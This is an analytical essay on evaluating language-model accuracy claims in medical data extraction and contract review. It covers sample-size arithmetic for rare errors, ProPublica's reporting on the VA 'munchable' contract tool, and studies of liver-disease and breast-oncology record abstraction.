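For a rate of 1 in 100,000, n is about 300,000. The table shows how much work this would take. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to mark the errors in one AI-generated summary. A check for severe errors alone might be much quicker, so the last column assumes five minutes per summary.

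| Claimed rate | Checks needed, with no errors found | Hours at 92 minutes each | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 250 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 25,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 | 250,000 |

Even at five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. If the checkers notice only 80% of severe errors, the company needs 375,000 checks, even if they find none. If they notice every severe error and find one, it needs about 474,000 in total.

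A company can also fail this test when its claim is true. If its real error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the rate it advertises, there is a 78% chance that 300,000 checks will find at least one error. To be fairly sure of passing, the company needs a real error rate far below the one it advertises.

Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the total at more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. But a doctor who reads a summary notices an error only if it conflicts with something they know or look up. If doctors report one severe error in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear to be 1 in 100,000.

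Software that flags suspicious summaries can help reviewers find errors faster, but it doesn't remove the need for a large sample. The company would still have to show that the unflagged summaries hardly ever contain a severe error, which again takes about 300,000 checks.

Small tests can support only modest claims. In the pilot that epocrates describes, reviewers judged none of 100 summaries likely to cause severe harm. This is reassuring, but the true rate of such summaries could still be as high as 3%.

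### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

An organisation can also rely on a model without any accuracy figure. In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool to do this for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, and finished the first version on his second day. The tool applied the label "munchable" to contracts it classified as ones the VA could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and its results, and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

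The tool used a language model first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable." In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because that was what the VA had under contract.

The extraction step made large errors. The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica describes these values as hallucinated, but also reports that some errors came from outdated versions of contracts or from unrelated numbers on the page. The correct values were in public databases, and comparing the output with one of them, or counting how often each value appeared, would have exposed the problem before anyone read a contract.

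Correct values wouldn't have fixed the judgement step, because the fault was in its criteria. The prompt included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but it didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain how to recognise a reasonable price. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It also flagged a contract for checking medical records and billing, even though it described the work as essential. In both cases the model apparently identified the contract's purpose correctly and arguably followed its instructions.

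Some of the necessary information wasn't in the contracts. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporter Brandon Roberts points out that the model couldn't determine what the people working under a contract actually did.

ProPublica also found that the developers' clarifications in the prompt about past errors all concerned contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly. Such changes catch more of the contracts the developers want to cancel, but they usually add false flags too.

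In one case, a failed extraction led to a bad judgement. The model returned "not found" for every field, then labelled the contract "munchable" because it had found no evidence of essential medical care. The contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, which its text described as critical safety devices. The model had treated missing information as evidence against the contract. A simple rule could have sent any record with no extracted values to a person for review.

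Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values, that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that he would never recommend acting on the tool's output alone. The VA called its contract review "a commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that VA employees, including the experts responsible for each contract, reviewed every decision at several levels, and that the cancellations wouldn't harm veterans' care.

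If the VA's reviews were as thorough as it says, many of the tool's errors would have done little harm, because the tool only listed contracts for staff to look at. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. Reviewers may have had their own reasons, so this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. VA staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. But this was before Lavingia's tool, so it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed his list.

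ProPublica's examples also don't show what share of the 2,000 flags were wrong. Measuring that would require experts to judge a random sample of contracts without seeing the model's answers. They would need to score the extracted values separately, because a tool could get every value right and still flag the wrong contracts.

### Physician-level accuracy on liver disease

*General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy*, a 2026 study of liver disease, provides a stronger kind of evidence. It tested HeLIX, a protocol in which Gemini 3 Pro reasons through the case, fills in a fixed schema and verifies the evidence. The model extracted 45 variables from each of 50 hospital discharge summaries, and 99.24% of the 2,250 values matched those from a manual review. The model hallucinated only two values. The process was 13 times as fast as manual extraction and cost 95%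 less.

The result is very good, but the discharge summaries were simulated. The researchers designed them to be complex and to vary as real ones do, but each was a single document written for a test. A real patient's history may be spread over hundreds of documents written without a schema in mind.

Much older models have also done well on synthetic notes. Ntinopoulos, Rodriguez Cetina Biefer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for data extraction*, tested 18 models on 50 such notes. *Harnessing LLMs for medical data extraction* reports that eight of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 from 2023, were more than 98% accurate. If models from 2023 could do that, a 99% score on simulated documents is a poor guide to how a model will handle real charts.

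The liver study's average also doesn't show where the errors were. About 17 values were wrong, all in ten of the 45 variables, so the error rate on those ten was about 3.4%. As many as 17 of the 50 summaries may have contained an error. Two errors were critical, and both gave the wrong cause for a disease with several contributing factors. These two make up less than 0.1% of the values, but if they concerned different patients, 4% of the patients had a critical error, and with only 50 summaries the true share could be from 0.5% to 14%.

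A claim of "physician-level" accuracy also needs a comparison with physicians. The 99.24% measures how often the model agreed with the manual consensus, which was the reference, but we can't tell from it whether one physician working alone would have agreed more or less often.

Less favourable studies don't contradict this result, because they measured something else.

| Study | Documents | What counted as correct | Result |
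|---|---|---|---|
| HeLIX | 50 simulated discharge summaries | A match with the manual consensus | 99.2% of values |
| Cardiac registry | Real records of 25 patients | An exact or partial match | 89.6% of answers |
| Cancer registry | Real reports on 5,939 patients | The exact date | About 55% of dates |

Models can score high on real charts too. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested models on the charts of 100 breast cancer patients. The median chart was about 3,100 pages long. Their software searched each chart for relevant passages and gave them to the model. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with an oncologist at least 90% of the time on each of the 13 variables other than drug treatment. Dates counted as correct if they were within 90 days.

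Whether those models were "human-level" depends on which humans they are compared with. When the best model listed the cancer drugs each patient had received, its overlap with the oncologist's list was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second oncologist scored 0.95, and research coordinators scored 0.70.

High agreement didn't guarantee the same research findings either. In the oncologists' data, patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors had a risk of death 1.86 times that of other patients (95% interval 1.18 to 2.93). With the two models' data, the estimates were 1.66 and 1.60, and both intervals included 1, the value for no difference in risk. Dickerson and colleagues reasonably describe the estimates as similar, but a researcher who looked only at statistical significance would have drawn a different conclusion from the models' data than from the oncologists'.

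The title of the liver study says that models "can" achieve physician-level accuracy, a claim that one favourable case is enough to support. A hospital needs to know how accurate a model will usually be on its own records, which can't be determined from the study's simulated summaries.

### When people claim that models can't do a task

A failed test shows that one system failed under particular conditions, but people often cite it as evidence that language models in general can't do the task.

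A study may find low accuracy because it tested an old or small model. In the cancer registry study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same reports. Someone who had tested only the smaller models might have concluded that language models can't abstract cancer records.

The test set-up can also cause failures unrelated to how well a model reads. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b failed about a quarter of the time when it had to return its answers through a software tool. The researchers completed the test by changing the prompt so that the model wrote its answers as text. They later found a likely cause when the smaller gpt-oss-20b revealed a hidden instruction that it had no access to tools. Similarly, many of the attempts behind the 0% rate of valid outputs on company filings in *ExtractBench* failed because of a stray comma.

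A single model call may include work that other software does better, such as calculating a patient's risk score, where models can make arithmetic mistakes. At a German heart centre, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) studied a way around this in which the model extracts the inputs and ordinary code calculates the score.

Sometimes a model gets an answer wrong because the text it receives doesn't contain it. When Dickerson and colleagues tried their software on a second group of patients, the models made one error about whether a cancer had returned. That patient's recurrence appeared only in another hospital's notes, which the software didn't have.

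Strict scoring can make a model look incapable and can change which model looks best. Dickerson and colleagues' two best models estimated the date when breast cancer had spread. One was within 90 days for 90% of patients, and also within 30 days for 90%. The other was within 90 days for 96% of patients but within 30 days for only 82%. The right margin depends on the purpose, so neither model is better for every use.

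Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica in response to the VA tool that AI is "absolutely the wrong tool for this". He is right about contract values, which the VA could have looked up. But the tool's bad judgements came from an older model that received only the first few pages of each contract and undefined criteria. According to ProPublica, OpenAI already had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. The failure doesn't show how well a current model would do with whole contracts and clear criteria, although no model could supply a policy that the VA hadn't decided on.

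These explanations can also become excuses for a model's failures. If researchers keep changing the prompt, the tools and the scoring until a model passes, they have fitted the test to the model. In a fair rerun, they settle the changes first and then test the model on new documents.

Scoring a model and a person by the same rule helps to show whether low scores come from strict scoring or from a hard task. Dickerson and colleagues asked oncologists and four models to reconstruct each patient's lines of therapy, the successive combinations of drugs the patient received. A second oncologist's answers had an overlap of 0.86 with the first's, compared with 0.77 for the best model. Strict scoring alone can't explain this gap, because it applied to both. But the oncologists could read the whole chart, while the models were given only passages selected by software, and all four models dated from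 2024 or 2025. To find out whether the remaining difficulty lies in the reasoning, researchers would need to give a current model the whole chart and let it search.
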